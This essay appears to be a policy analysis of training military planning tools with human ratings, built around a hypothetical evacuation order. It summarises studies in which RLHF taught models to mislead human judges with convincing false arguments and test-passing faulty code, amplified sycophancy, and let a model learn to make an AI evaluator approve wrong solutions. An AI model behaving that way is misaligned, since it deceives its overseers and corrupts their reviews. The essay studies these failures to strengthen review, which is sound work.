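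The data that would explain a planner's choice is often missing. *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (Nextgov, 2025) reports Tadross's account of aircraft that were rerouted for reasons nobody collected, because the discussion took place in a chat system. European Command went from about three data sources to about 200 live ones in under a year, so a command can connect its databases with effort, but it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. A tool that learns from rerouted flights without the reasons might learn to avoid a safe route because of one day's thunderstorm.

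Much of this information is also classified. Stackpole notes that developers have to train such models in expensive, highly secured computing centres instead of the public cloud. SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* recommended in 2023 that the Pentagon acquire its own models, partly so that it could fine-tune them without sending information to an uncleared commercial model. This obstacle has since become smaller. In September 2025, Scale AI announced a five-year, $100 million agreement that lets defence staff modify and test models using classified information, according to GovConWire. The agreement provides a place to train a model, but staffs still have to produce the ratings.

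### Ratings without outcomes

Planners usually rate a draft before anyone carries it out, and many plans are never carried out. The reward model therefore learns which plans look good to planners. A simulator could supply the missing outcomes. *AGAMOTTO*, by Corbett (2026) of the U.S. Army Cyber Institute, tried this with a small infantry attack. A program controlling a squad of about ten soldiers practised against a similar enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village. The simulator rewarded the program for killing enemies and penalised it for losing soldiers, so no human rater was involved.

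Corbett tested five variants, with a limit of six hours because small units often have only hours to plan. All five finished within four hours, but none reached the standard for a successful attack. The variant with the highest average reward, 8.66, had no losses and inflicted none. The rewards may partly explain this. The squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and could make up to 5,000 decisions, so an approach could in principle earn ten points, compared with about 9.5 for destroying a squad of ten. Corbett's own explanation is that the program found a fairly good path and stopped looking for a better one too early.

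Corbett now proposes to start the training from the leader's own plan and let the program improve on it, but has not yet tested this. If it works, the simulator would reduce the need for raters, but people would still have to use their judgement to write the first plan, set the rewards and decide what the simulator represents. Corbett's simulator could not represent scouting ahead or taking cover inside a building, so a plan that depended on either would get no credit for it.

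### Contracts that pay only for licences

The Army War College found that its feedback on Donovan was of little use without money to act on it. Wilcox and Pfaff trace the problem to GIDE, the Pentagon programme that paid for the licences, which gave the government no way to fund further development. Vendors, meanwhile, said at a Pentagon conference that September that they struggled to get valid feedback from operational users. The War College has since looked for other funding, including research agreements with companies and a federal programme for small businesses.

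RLHF might not have fixed Donovan's worst faults anyway. Ratings can teach a model to guess more plausible movement times, but they don't give it a way to calculate them. Donovan's poor memory also limited what it could learn from users during the game. Both faults needed changes to the software.

A staff that does pay for training could lose the benefit when the Pentagon adopts a newer model or drops a supplier, as it was preparing to do with Anthropic. The staff can't simply transfer the adjusted weights of one company's model to another's. The government can reuse the comparisons if the contract lets it keep them, but they would cover the old model's drafts, so planners would have to start rating the new model's drafts.

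## What happens to a model when its raters miss errors

Suppose many planners compare two drafts of the Velm evacuation order. One is polished, but the trucks don't have enough fuel for its three lifts, so they will stop at the airfield with 400 people still in the town. The other is clumsily written but sound, because the trucks make only two lifts and the last 400 people walk to high ground. Suppose also that 30% of the planners notice the fuel shortage and choose the sound draft, while the other 70% choose the polished one. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught errors at about that rate.

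A reward model that fits these choices scores the polished draft higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. More ratings of the same kind don't correct this, but only measure the planners' mistake more precisely. The chance that most ratings favour the sound draft is about 5% with ten ratings and practically zero with 1,000.

Training can then make the flaw more common in drafts than it was in the planners' choices. Suppose the drafting model starts out equally likely to write either draft. The trained model writes the polished draft 70% of the time if β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 1. This rises to 84% if β is 0.5 and to over 99.9% if β is 0.1.

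Raters can miss most errors and still improve a model, provided that the flawed drafts don't also look better to them. Suppose raters compare a sound draft with a flawed one, and 30% notice the flaw. If the rest choose at random, the sound draft wins 65% of the comparisons (30% plus half of 70%), and training makes the flaw rarer. The flawed draft wins most comparisons only if more than about 71% of the raters who miss the flaw prefer it.

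### When imperfect ratings improved accuracy

OpenAI's work on GPT-3 in 2022 is the classic case for RLHF. The contractors who rated the answers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues still found that the trained model invented information less often than GPT-3 and gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Even allowing for the example answers that the contractors also wrote for training, the ratings evidently didn't have to be very reliable.

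The trained model also sometimes accepted false premises, as when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because the training data contained few such questions. Similarly, if planners never rate drafts for impossible requests, such as three lifts with fuel for only two, a model may learn to write the order instead of objecting. The trained model also hedged too much on simple questions, perhaps because the researchers had told raters to reward humility. The instructions given to raters can therefore affect a model as much as the raters' knowledge does.

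### Learning to be right or to look right

The best-known evidence against relying on ratings comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People judged 250 outputs from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

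The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. One had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about similar stories. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
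|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 53% to 30%. They still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly more time on the programs than before, so the drop wasn't due to less effort. After RLHF, the model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests people wrote for them. One program passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the official tests. A planning model could similarly learn to get the driving times right, because staffs check those, and still get the fuel wrong.

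A later replication casts doubt on how large these effects are. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for the first case. They found that the original code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story text. With so much information missing, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue well.

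Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full story.

This is good evidence that training on general human preferences can make a model more accurate. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, so it is unclear whether people would have become worse at catching the remaining wrong answers. They also did not repeat the training for the other two cases, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so neither experiment provides much evidence about the size of the effect in current models.

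Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often lack information too. That is a weak defence of an experiment meant to represent ordinary RLHF, but it describes planning fairly well. Planners who rate the Velm order without opening the stock report can't tell whether the battalion has enough fuel. If they do open it, the reward model needs a copy too. Otherwise, its training data will record only that they disliked a well-written order. A staff that wants to learn from its ratings should therefore store the documents raters used for each comparison along with their choice.

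### How style affects ratings

In the invented case, the polished draft wins because people who miss its flaw like its style. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of this in how online workers rated AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored overall quality and another marked specific errors. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than a refusal to answer did.

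The researchers then instructed the models to write either cautiously or assertively, and checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. The workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was largest for assertive texts. The workers also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, although this could partly be because good answers sound more assertive. Raters could prefer a draft that orders a third lift without any warning to one that includes the warning "fuel may be insufficient for a third lift".

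Reward models can add biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. In a plan, vague wording can hide an omission, as it did when a briefing mentioned "willing regional partners" without naming the seven governments.

Raters may also favour drafts that agree with the person who asked for them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several new responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

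Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the request and rates the answer, but they have not tested this. Such a bias would be a problem for tools that learn from planners as they work, because a planner who asked for three lifts would also judge whether three lifts were a good idea. Having a colleague rate the draft might help if the colleague doesn't share the mistake.

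Training for style alone can also reduce accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote AI responses from real conversations in a warmer tone and trained five models to imitate them. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, and by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except on one test for the smallest model, so a staff that relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

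This finding has limited bearing on military tools, because the researchers trained the models on examples rather than ratings, and few staffs want a warm planning assistant. The version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), also describes three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. Military writing is closer to that style, so teaching a model the staff's format need not make it less accurate, though a tone chosen to instil confidence would be riskier.

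### Whether a staff would notice

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts ratings they held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this test cannot reveal a bias that affects all the raters. If 70% of planners overlook the fuel shortage, a reward model that also overlooks it will predict the held-back ratings best.

The test is also insensitive to random mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the raters' choices before training reward models on them. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing half removed all the signal, so choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing one at random. Yet the chosen answer's score still rose with the number of candidates, so developers who watched only the score would have thought the answers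 were improving.

Mistakes did much more damage on pairs of similar quality than on pairs with a clear winner. Planners are also likely to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, such as two orders that differ only in whether the fuel will last.

Recording raters' reasons, as Jensen proposes for military students, might expose some mistakes. But Wu also had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases he secretly showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't report 91% of the switches, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. These were online workers judging unfamiliar text, and an officer who has argued for a course of action would probably notice a switch. Even so, a reason written after a choice may not be the real one. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before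 they choose.

### Expert raters and more time

Using expert raters can improve ratings, but general expertise may not be enough. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were qualified to judge every reply they saw, and they still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Experts help most when the fault lies in their own field or concerns something they know about this operation. A logistician is likely to ask about fuel, and the engineer who issued the bridge warning would notice that the order has no second route. Someone who heard the commander's briefing would object to moving the hospital last. An outside expert in doctrine might miss all three faults.

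A few obvious examples of a fault can also outweigh many subtle ones, because the reward depends on the logarithm of the odds. Suppose planners compare four pairs of drafts, and one draft in each pair ignores the fuel stock. In three pairs, 70% choose the faulty draft. In the fourth, the fault is so obvious that 95% choose the sound one. About 54% of all the choices are for faulty drafts, but sound drafts score 0.1 higher on average, because the fourth pair adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to their total and the other three subtract 3 × ln(0.70/0.30), or 2.54. Shapira and colleagues prove this result in general for an ideal reward model. In practice, the reward model would also have to treat the four faults as the same kind.

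Giving raters more time can also help. In Lijo's model of checking, if 30% of people find a fault in a given time, 51% find it in twice that time. The table applies this to the fuel shortage, still assuming that everyone who misses the shortage chooses the polished draft.

| Time per comparison | Planners who notice | Draft with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 30% | Flawed, by 0.85 |
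| Twice as long | 51% | Sound, by 0.04 |
| Three times as long | 66% | Sound, by 0.65 |
| Four times as long | 76% | Sound, by 1.15 |

Doubling the time per comparison only just reverses the preference, so a staff with limited hours might do better to make a quarter as many comparisons and spend four times as long on each. Extra time helps raters catch errors in the driving time, which anyone can recalculate, and in the fuel, if they have the stock report. It doesn't help with the hospital if they have never heard about the generators, or with the bridge if they have never heard about the engineers' warning.

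In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the second reward model for the stories was trained on ratings from people with no time limit, and false acceptances rose just as much as with the first. But that reward model was never given the stories, so we can learn little from the result about whether unhurried ratings work when the evidence is available.

### Ratings after the outcome

Raters could also judge a plan after seeing its results. *RLHS* (2025) tested a version of this in which people or models rated an AI consultant's advice after seeing its simulated results. Training on these ratings produced advice that served users better than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied. *RLHS* cautions that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages, which would include most military operations.

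In the Velm case, a realistic simulation would expose three of the four faults. The trucks would arrive late, the hospital would lose power with patients still inside, and the third lift would never leave the airfield. Raters wouldn't need to anticipate any of these problems.

The missing branch would matter only in runs where the bridge closes early. If that happens in one run in ten, the order without a second route does just as well in the other nine and is shorter. Raters who each see a single run might prefer it nine times out of ten. A comparison records which order a rater preferred but not by how much, so stranding hundreds of people in the tenth run would count no more than saving a few paragraphs in one of the others. Showing each rater a set of runs that includes the early closure would be better, but someone would have to think of including it.

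### Rewards from a checker

Wen and colleagues also tested using an automatic check to reward the model only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and false acceptances increased much less than with the original rewards. On the stories, people more often said they were unsure, because the model had not learned to write convincing arguments.

For the Velm order, a program could check the driving time and the fuel. It could also check that the patients leave before noon, if someone had entered the commander's priority as a rule. But it could not determine whether the hospital should come first, and it would reward a plan that passed every rule but failed for a reason the rules left out. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists such gaps in tests and rules among the main weaknesses of automatic rewards.

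An AI judge with a list of criteria can cover more of a plan, but it also makes mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), such judges mostly err by accepting too much. On scientific criteria, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and a false-negative rate of 4.4%. When researchers used a weak judge to train a model on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not actually met grew from 39% to 65%. That trend did not appear with a strong judge. However, judges that did not use the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the list had left out something important. A planning model could learn to satisfy a criterion about branches by writing "an alternative route is available" without checking that trucks can use the route.

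A fallible evaluator can remain useful if some of the correct answers are known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded according to an AI evaluator's judgments first became better at reasoning. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Military schools could supply such answers for fuel, distances and timings, but not for what an enemy will do.

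### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Even when ratings improve a model, they may not improve the plans that a headquarters issues after review. Raters and reviewers are often the same people or have the same training, so they tend to notice the same errors. Training on the ratings then mainly removes errors that reviewers would have caught anyway.

In the earlier example, the staff's drafts contain four errors in 200 claims, two easy ones that every reviewer finds and two hard ones that a reviewer finds only one time in five. The table shows the results if training on ratings removes 90% of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, and if a checker also removes half of the hard ones.

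| Drafting model | Easy errors | Hard errors | Errors found in review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained on ratings | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trained on ratings, less careful reviewer | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Trained on ratings and a checker | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Training on ratings cuts the errors in the drafts by nearly half but leaves the final plans no better. It does save the reviewer time, because there are fewer corrections to make. But if finding few errors makes the reviewer less careful, and the chance of catching a hard one falls from 20% to 10%, the final plans get slightly worse. If training also made the hard errors more convincing, as Wen and colleagues reported, the effect on the final plans would be similar even with a careful reviewer.

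None of these studies followed reviewers over time to see whether they relaxed as a model improved, so the link to complacency rests on the earlier research on automation and rare errors. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) gives a further reason for concern. It trained a model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was correct. The model became more accurate, but when it checked its own work it flagged only about 45% of its errors, down from 67.8% before the training. The remaining errors may have been harder to recognise, but a planner who relied on the model's warnings would have been alerted to a smaller share of its errors.

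RLHF can therefore reduce the work of reviewing a plan, but it doesn't reduce the need for review if the planners rating the drafts miss the serious errors. A staff could reasonably spend less time checking results that a reliable program has verified, such as driving times, and more on the commander's priorities and what the draft leaves out. Fewer corrections alone don't justify checking less overall. Reviewers in the last two rows of the table make equally few corrections, but one staff sends out more than twice as many errors as the other.

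## Methods for making review catch more

If training leaves the hard errors in a draft, the staff has to find them in review. Proposed methods for helping reviewers include sketching the plan by hand before reading the draft and deliberately adding errors to the draft. Researchers have tested only some of these methods, mostly on tasks other than military planning.

### Thinking before reading the draft

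Wilcox and Metcalf watched a War College team follow a faulty plan from the AI tool Donovan. Afterward, they advised planners to think about a problem before "running it by" a model, and then to use its answer to look for their own blind spots. They also advised planners who notice that the tool is weakening their understanding of the mission to work without it until they recover that understanding.

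Luke Herrington, who teaches at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, turns similar advice into a prompt template in *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (RealClearWire, 2026). The user describes the task and its background, then completes the sentence "Here's what I think". The model must restate the user's ideas, ask questions about them, and wait for the answers before writing the product. Herrington reports no test of whether the template leads to better plans, and concedes that a user who just types "I don't know" will get little from it.

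The closest evidence comes from comparing two experiments described earlier. People who answered before seeing any advice were much less ready to adopt it than people who could open a chatbot straight away. But the two experiments used very different tasks, and neither randomly varied whether people answered first. The brigade at Fort Polk also worked out its plan by hand before a tool wrote it up, and its section chiefs caught several errors. A proper test would randomly choose half the planners to sketch a plan first, then give all of them the same faulty draft.

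Herrington's template has a drawback because it shows the model the planner's opinion. Models trained on ratings can agree with users too readily, so a planner who writes "I think three lifts will do" may get a well-written order for three lifts. Herrington suggests telling the model to act as a critical but fair partner. It may be safer to write the sketch down, leave it out of the prompt, and compare it with the draft afterwards. Even a short list of what the order must contain would help the planner notice omissions. For example, a reviewer who has written "what if the bridge closes early?" has a reason to check that the order includes a branch for that case.

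The main drawback of sketching a plan is the time it takes. In the office tasks that Lijo analysed, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work unaided and about 114 to get and review a model's draft. A 40-minute sketch would raise that to 154 minutes, which is still 2.6 times as fast as working unaided. But if the expert had to redo every draft that fell short, the sketch would raise the average from 360 to 400 minutes and leave almost no time saved, unless it made the repairs quicker. Planners may also become attached to their own sketch and reject a better plan.

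### Training on failures and fixed checkpoints

Wilcox and Metcalf also want staffs to "break" models in training, so that planners see how the models fail before depending on them in an operation. But such lessons can go out of date quickly. Donovan was bad at calculating movement times in 2025, for example, but that error is now fairly rare. Faults caused by missing information should last longer. An instructor could withhold the engineers' warning about the bridge, have any model write the Velm order, and ask the class what is wrong with it.

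The evidence that training works is mixed. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse when some of the AI's advice was faulty, and most people who had just completed a tutorial on an assistant's limits still let it fail in the way the tutorial described. But in Shaw and Nave's study, a small payment and immediate feedback together led people to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. Practising on drafts with known errors and seeing the answers straight afterwards might therefore help more than a lecture. Nobody knows whether the effect would last once the feedback stopped.

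Chapa and Cantu recommend introductory training, practice scenarios and coaching from colleagues, starting with a few people if nobody on the staff has experience. They also recommend fixed checkpoints during mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. The team must consult the model at these checkpoints, because Chapa and Cantu had seen students ignore it. A staff worried about faulty drafts needs a different checkpoint, where work stops until a named person has checked the fuel figures.

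The Army's staff college used a similar checkpoint in its November 2025 wargame. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes staff groups meeting to "confer and validate results" after the AI had worked out the enemy's reaction. The formal check lasted only 60 to 90 seconds, so a checkpoint doesn't guarantee enough time to check.

Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, uses a more formal arrangement for its AI agents. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that agents check in with a human team every day, and that a governance board decides which tasks they may eventually do unsupervised. The command's head said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If the officer needed 27% as long to review that work as to do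 it, as in Lijo's office tasks, checking the agent's two days of output would take about seven weeks. Much of it may not need such a close check, but Ceder doesn't report how the board decides which tasks can go unsupervised.

### Sources attached to each claim

A planning tool can also link each claim in a draft to its source document. A reviewer who doubts that a truck burns 40 litres per 100 km could then open the consumption table in a few seconds. In Lijo's model, if links cut the average time to find a fault from five minutes to one, a reviewer who spends two minutes has an 86% chance of finding it, up from 33%.

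This benefit depends on the reviewer opening the link. Someone who opens five of 20 links at random can catch at most about a quarter of the claims that contradict their sources. Lijo's AI reviewer usually looked nothing up after being told that errors were rare, and a busy planner might do the same. The published accounts of the military trials don't include how often officers opened a source, although the software could easily record it. Those records would also show which sections of a plan nobody had checked.

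A link that nobody opens could do harm by making a claim look verified, as the familiar format may have done for the report on the Chinese ship. Opening the link won't help if the source is wrong. For example, a draft that listed the school in Minab as a naval facility could have cited the official target database.

Citations support only the claims a plan makes, so they don't show what it leaves out. It might help if the software also listed the documents it was given but did not cite. If the engineers' warning was among them, its title would appear on the list, and the reviewer could ask why the order ignored it. But if the list were long and full of irrelevant documents, reviewers would soon learn to skip it.

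### Software that checks what can be computed

Some claims in a plan can be checked without a human reader. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a model should suggest plans and separate programs, called critics, should test them. One critic might check the timeline, another the resources, and a third whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. A critic can simply reject a plan, list what is wrong with it or suggest a change. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes every critic that checks correctness.

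People help write the rules for each field and complete the description of each problem, but they don't take part in the loop of attempts and corrections. Kambhampati and colleagues think correcting every attempt would take people too long. They also worry that someone who keeps prompting a model may unknowingly supply the answer, as happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

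With an external checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, a model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% in Logistics, which involves moving packages. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with disguised names, because it seldom suggested a plausible plan. Even there, any plan that passed was correct under the checker's rules. A weak model in this arrangement mostly fails by producing no approved plan, which is much safer for a planning staff than producing a faulty one.

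The title's claim that LLMs can't plan was based on models such as GPT-4, and current models plan far better. The argument for checkers doesn't depend on that claim, because a program that compares fuel needed with fuel available works equally well whether a good model, a bad model or a person wrote the plan.

#### VeriPlan

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) tested such a checker with ordinary users. The user describes a task, and GPT-4 writes a plan. Prompted separately, GPT-4 also extracts rules from the description, such as "only one person can be escorted at a time", and translates them into formal logic. The system shows the rules in ordinary language, and the user ticks the correct ones and sets how strictly each should apply. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then tests the plan and reports any broken rules to the user and to GPT-4,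 which has up to three attempts to get the plan right.

The researchers recruited 12 people through university mailing lists. Each tried two of three tasks: moving patients through a hospital, cooking for a dinner party and scheduling a busy week. They used the full system and three reduced versions in random order. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When they couldn't correct the rules, five of them gave up after at most two attempts. One said it was impossible to trust the plans without being sure the rules were right.

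The study measured how good people thought the plans were. It didn't count the errors in the plans or the errors people caught, so it shows that users like having a checker but not that their plans improved.

The VeriPlan paper also shows how a checker can miss errors. One of its example rules says that playtime comes after the children have been picked up from school, but the formula beside it requires only that both events happen, in either order. If a similar mistake turned "the patients leave before noon" into "the patients leave", the checker would approve the Velm order. The user might not notice, because the system translates the formula back into ordinary language and could restore the missing deadline. The strictness setting can also let errors through, because VeriPlan is less likely to test a plan against a rule that the user has relaxed, and four participants were unsure what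 the setting did.

#### Checking a movement time

A checker for the Velm order needs the distance *D*, the speed *v*, the starting time, and the time *t* that the trucks spend unloading at the airfield and loading again in the town. The trucks return between lifts, so lift number *k* leaves

(*k* − 1) × (2*D*/*v* + *t*)

after the first one and arrives *D*/*v* later. The program compares these times with the ones in the draft and with the deadlines. The table shows the third lift, which carries the hospital's patients.

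| Assumptions | One-way trip | Third lift leaves | Third lift arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's own figure | 1 hour | 1200 | 1300 |
| 40 km/h, no loading time | 1.5 hours | 1400 | 1530 |
| 40 km/h, 45 minutes to unload and load | 1.5 hours | 1530 | 1700 |
| 30 km/h, 45 minutes to unload and load | 2 hours | 1730 | 1930 |

The program would reject the draft because 60 km at 40 km/h takes longer than an hour. It would also show that the wrong driving time partly hides the wrong loading sequence, a connection that a human reader could miss. With the draft's figure, the patients seem to leave at noon, just as the generators run out of fuel.

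The last row shows how much the result depends on the inputs. If a column of loaded trucks averages only 30 km/h, the third lift has half an hour to reach and cross the bridge before it closes at 1800. It succeeds only if the bridge is within 15 km of the town, and the order doesn't give the bridge's position. The program can't determine which speed is realistic, so someone who has driven in a convoy should choose it.

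#### Faults that a checker misses

A checker tests a plan against the rules and facts it is given, so it can't find errors in them. If the stock report lists 2,500 litres of fuel but a thief has taken 1,000, a plan that needs the missing fuel still passes. If nobody enters the hospital's deadline, a plan that evacuates the hospital last also passes. If the commander said "first" but somebody enters "before noon", a plan that moves the patients in the second lift could pass with 15 minutes to spare, assuming a speed of 40 km/h and including loading time.

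A program can require every order to have a branch, but it can't identify the bridge as the most likely point of failure unless someone has entered the warning. It also can't assess the enemy's intentions or the commander's priorities. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to specialists in NASA mission planning, who each certify that they have no objection from their own point of view. A plan can therefore pass every critic's check and still be bad.

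### A second model as critic

A second language model can comment on the parts of a plan that no program can calculate. OpenAI tested this idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' criticism to human criticism in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

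The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer false ones, so the contractors seem to have contributed mainly by discarding false alarms. This is harder in planning, because a reviewer can't test a war plan by running it, as they could with code.

False alarms matter more as drafts improve. Suppose each draft has 20 claims, an average of 2% are wrong, and a critic finds 60% of the errors but also raises one false alarm per draft. The critic will find an average of 0.24 errors per draft, so about four in five of its warnings will be false. A planner who learns this may start dismissing all the warnings.

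#### Asking for a recommendation or for a check

How people phrase a request can affect how critical a model is. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six cases in which a company's results had improved after it adopted AI but the evidence couldn't show that AI was the cause. When asked to examine the data academically, the models named a specific problem with the evidence, such as another change at the same time, in 92 to 100% of their answers. When asked for advice to present at a management meeting, they did so in only 7 to 18%.

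The same thing could happen in a headquarters. Suppose attacks on a supply road fell after the staff doubled its patrols, and a planner asks for a slide recommending more patrols. The model may write a persuasive slide without mentioning that the enemy had moved to another valley.

Okumura then asked each model to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". Where their first answers had ignored the problem, the models now named one in 71 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The extra prompt adds one sentence and a few seconds. Okumura also suggests having one agent write the proposal and another audit its causal claims, because the auditor would not be under the same pressure to be helpful. The experiment didn't test that arrangement. It also included no cases in which the evidence was good enough, so the extra prompt may have just made the models cautious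 about everything. All the prompts were in Japanese and concerned businesses.

In one case, the request for advice asked how the company should judge the matter, and 34 of 40 answers named a problem. In the other five cases, where the request was worded differently, one of 200 did. This is only one case, but a planner does no harm by asking "how should we judge this plan?" before "how should we present it?"

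#### Judging which plan is better

Finding a flaw is easier than judging which of two reasonable proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make the harder judgment, using proposals for AI safety research. As with courses of action, nobody can look up which proposal is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of them. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%.

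Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about ten points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models at other work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the people and the models, since the people apparently spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models did little reasoning and had no web search.

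Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. That is a small sample, but those 18 are the pairs most like a staff's comparison of courses of action, where every option answers the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. In planning, a model with this bias could favour a course of action that repeats the wording of the mission over one that would work.

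The researchers' own method may be more useful to a staff than the models' scores. They agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion and 68% after it, though the second figure counts only preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the text. Two planners who read a draft separately and then compare notes could also catch such mistakes, though this would take a second person's time.

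#### Shared blind spots

A critic model adds little if it misses what the drafting model missed. Choosing a critic from a different company may not be enough, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The AI systems that Litvak tested all missed the same seven deletions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that if every staff across an armed force uses similar models, fewer people will notice something new or deceptive that those models can't recognise. Herrington adds that an enemy with a similar model could predict the plans that a staff's model recommends.

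The critic should therefore have different information from the drafting model. Even the same model can find the missing branch if it reads the engineers' reports and the commander's notes, but it could only guess at the branch from the finished order alone.

### Fewer options for each reviewer

A staff can also ask for fewer options to review. Suppose an officer has 15 minutes and needs an average of five minutes to find a fault, as in Lijo's example. If there are ten options, the officer can spend 90 seconds on each and has a 26% chance of catching a faulty one. With three options, the officer can spend five minutes on each, and the chance rises to 63%. The table assumes that 30% of the options are faulty and that the officer approves all the sound ones.

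| Options reviewed | Faulty options | Options approved | Share of approved options that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Three | 0.9 | 2.4 | 14% |

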